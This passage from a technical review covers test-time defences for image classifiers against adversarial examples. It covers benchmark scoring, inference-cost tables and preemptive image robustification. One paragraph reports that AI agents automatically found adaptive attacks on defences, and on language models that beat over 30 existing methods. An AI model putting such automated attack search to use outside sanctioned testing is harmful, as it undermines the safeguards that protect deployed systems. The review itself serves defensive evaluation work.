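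The benchmark's scoring rule also suits these defences poorly. A perfect attack on the anti-adversary layer would lower its accuracy only to the static model's level, which was between 53% and 61% for the CIFAR-10 models in Alfarra and colleagues' tests. This would show that the layer adds nothing, but the benchmark would still count the defence as unbroken because its accuracy would be more than half the clean accuracy. A tester using an agent should therefore compare the accuracy under the agent's attack with the static model's robust accuracy.

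The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer can afford to try several before publishing. A run over the whole benchmark took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the attacked images through the defence, but if every agent fails, the designer has learned very little and still needs to carry out the full procedure.

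Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The result on SOAP is some evidence against this, although Croce and colleagues' attack was already public and could have been in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since giving the agent an earlier attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated search should become the minimum test for a defence.

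### What the running time could buy instead

Kulkarni and Weng compared several test-time defences on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, counting an image as correctly classified only if the defended model got it right under every attack. They ran three attacks on the defended model: AutoAttack, RayS and a version of PGD that averages over 20 random runs. They also tested it on images produced by six attacks on the static model. For the PGD attacks, they kept the highest-loss images, whether or not those images had fooled the static model.

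The table gives worst-case robust accuracy for three adversarially trained models, named after their training methods. OAAT and DAJAT use a small network, ResNet-18, and AWP uses a much larger one. The last row shows Kulkarni and Weng's own neuron-masking defence.

| Defence | OAAT (%) | DAJAT (%) | AWP (%) | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.01 | 52.45 | 56.12 | 1× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 51.00 | 52.45 | 56.11 | 8× |
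| Hedge Defense | 50.68 | 52.55 | 55.72 | 46× |
| SODEF | 50.67 | 52.95 | 56.05 | 2× |
| Neuron masking | 52.30 | 53.34 | 57.88 | 2× |

Only neuron masking improved all three models. Its 1.76-point gain on AWP is about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Kulkarni and Weng designed both the defence and the attacks, and later attacks have often overturned results like this.

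Croce and colleagues measured the inference times, which depend partly on hardware and on how well the code is written. The original anti-adversary code, for instance, makes an unnecessary extra forward pass. The next table shows how the slowdown would affect a service whose static model classifies 1,000 images per second. It includes SOAP and the five defences that Croce and colleagues tested on an adversarially trained model.

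| Defence | Inference time | Images per second | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 500 | −1.7 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 125 | 0.0 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 25 | −5.5 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 22 | −2.0 |
| Reverse attack | 407× | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| SOAP | 518× | 1.9 | +3.7 |

SOAP's gain is over a static model with no robustness. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached more than 40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with no extra computation at inference.

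An operator who can accept slower predictions could use a larger static network instead. Kulkarni and Weng tested two sizes of network with the same DAJAT training. Moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised worst-case robust accuracy from 52.45% to 57.72%, and clean accuracy from 85.71% to 88.71%. The larger network needs about 12 times as much computation per image, based on the number of multiplications in each network's layers. Adding Hedge Defense to ResNet-18 made predictions take 46 times as long and raised robust accuracy by only 0.10 points.

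The larger network does need more training. According to Kulkarni and Weng, training with TRADES takes 150 to 200 times as much computation as ordinary training. But the operator does this only once, or not at all if a suitable model is already public, while a nudge adds computation to every prediction. For a busy service, the larger network will usually be the better use of computation.

### Nudging the image before the attacker receives it

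In all these defences, the attacker alters the image before the defence nudges it. Moon, An and Song (2022) reverse the order in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*. They consider a user who uploads a photograph to a service that labels it automatically, and an attacker who intercepts and alters the upload. The user's software nudges the photograph before sending it and discards the original, so the attacker sees only the nudged version.

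The defender has to control the image before the attacker does, and needs the classifier's gradients to compute the nudge. The defence could suit a photo-sharing app whose owner also runs the classifier, but it gives no protection if the attacker supplies the photograph.

The defence looks for a nudge r that keeps the loss low even after the worst attack δ:

min_r max_δ L(f(x + r + δ), ŷ), with each pixel of r at most ε_d and each pixel of δ at most ε_a

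This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the defender adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. The label ŷ is again the model's own prediction, but this time for an unattacked image. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that Moon and colleagues tested classifies 86.72% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 51.68% after AutoAttack.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image or a random image within the defence budget.
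2. Run several PGD attacks on the current image, each from a different random start.
3. Average the gradients of the loss at the attacked images.
4. Move the current image along the average gradient in the direction that lowers the loss, then project it back to within ε_d of the original.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

The earlier two-class linear example shows why it matters whether the defender or the attacker changes the image first. The clean image has a margin of 2, and a change of 8/255 per pixel can move the margin by 3.14. If the defender goes first, the margin rises to 5.14 and the attacker can only bring it back to 2, so the prediction stays correct. If the attacker goes first, the margin falls to −1.14, and the defender's nudge of the same size toward the predicted class, which is now wrong, lowers it to −4.27.

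Making the prediction more confident is enough in a linear model, but in a deep network a confidently classified image can still have adversarial images nearby, so the algorithm attacks the image at every round.

Moon and colleagues tested the method with equal budgets for the attacker and the defence. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with a per-pixel budget, when the attacker knows the classifier but doesn't know about the nudge.

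| Data set and training | Clean (%) | Attacked, no nudge (%) | Attacked, nudged first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.72 | 51.68 | 81.70 |
| CIFAR-10, training for the nudge | 88.54 | Not reported | 82.88 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 56.24 | 27.52 | 47.14 |
| ImageNet, training for the nudge | 61.01 | Not reported | 48.24 |

The budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Training for the nudge first moves each image toward its true class, then attacks the nudged image and fits the model to the result. The original images can therefore stay near a decision boundary as long as the nudged ones are far from it, which probably explains the higher clean accuracy.

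Moon and colleagues' rules make the task harder for an attacker who knows about the nudge, because the attacked image must lie within ε_a of the original, which the attacker has never seen. Their adaptive attack estimates the original by running the defence's updates in reverse, then attacks the estimate. Under the per-pixel limit, a single pixel outside the allowed range disqualifies an attacked image. The attack never succeeded under this limit, so accuracy stayed at the clean 86.72%.

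We can infer little about real attackers from that result, because nobody downstream has the original image. An interceptor therefore has no reason to stay close to it and can attack the nudged image. This gives the 81.70% in the table, which is still only an upper bound.

When Moon and colleagues limited the attack by straight-line distance instead, knowing about the nudge helped the attacker. The CIFAR-10 network trained for the nudge had 89.32% accuracy under the uninformed attack and 80.79% under the adaptive one, while the adversarially trained network without a nudge had 71.21%. Starting the defence from a random point made the original image much harder to recover, and most of the adaptive attack's images still fell outside the allowed distance.

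Better evidence comes from tests that don't rely on an attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, which makes it possible to prove, with high probability, that no change below a certain straight-line distance can alter the label. With smoothed classifiers, nudging images first raised the share with a correct and provably stable label from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet. Obfuscated gradients can't produce such a gain. However, the proof applies only to smoothed classifiers and to changes made after the nudge.
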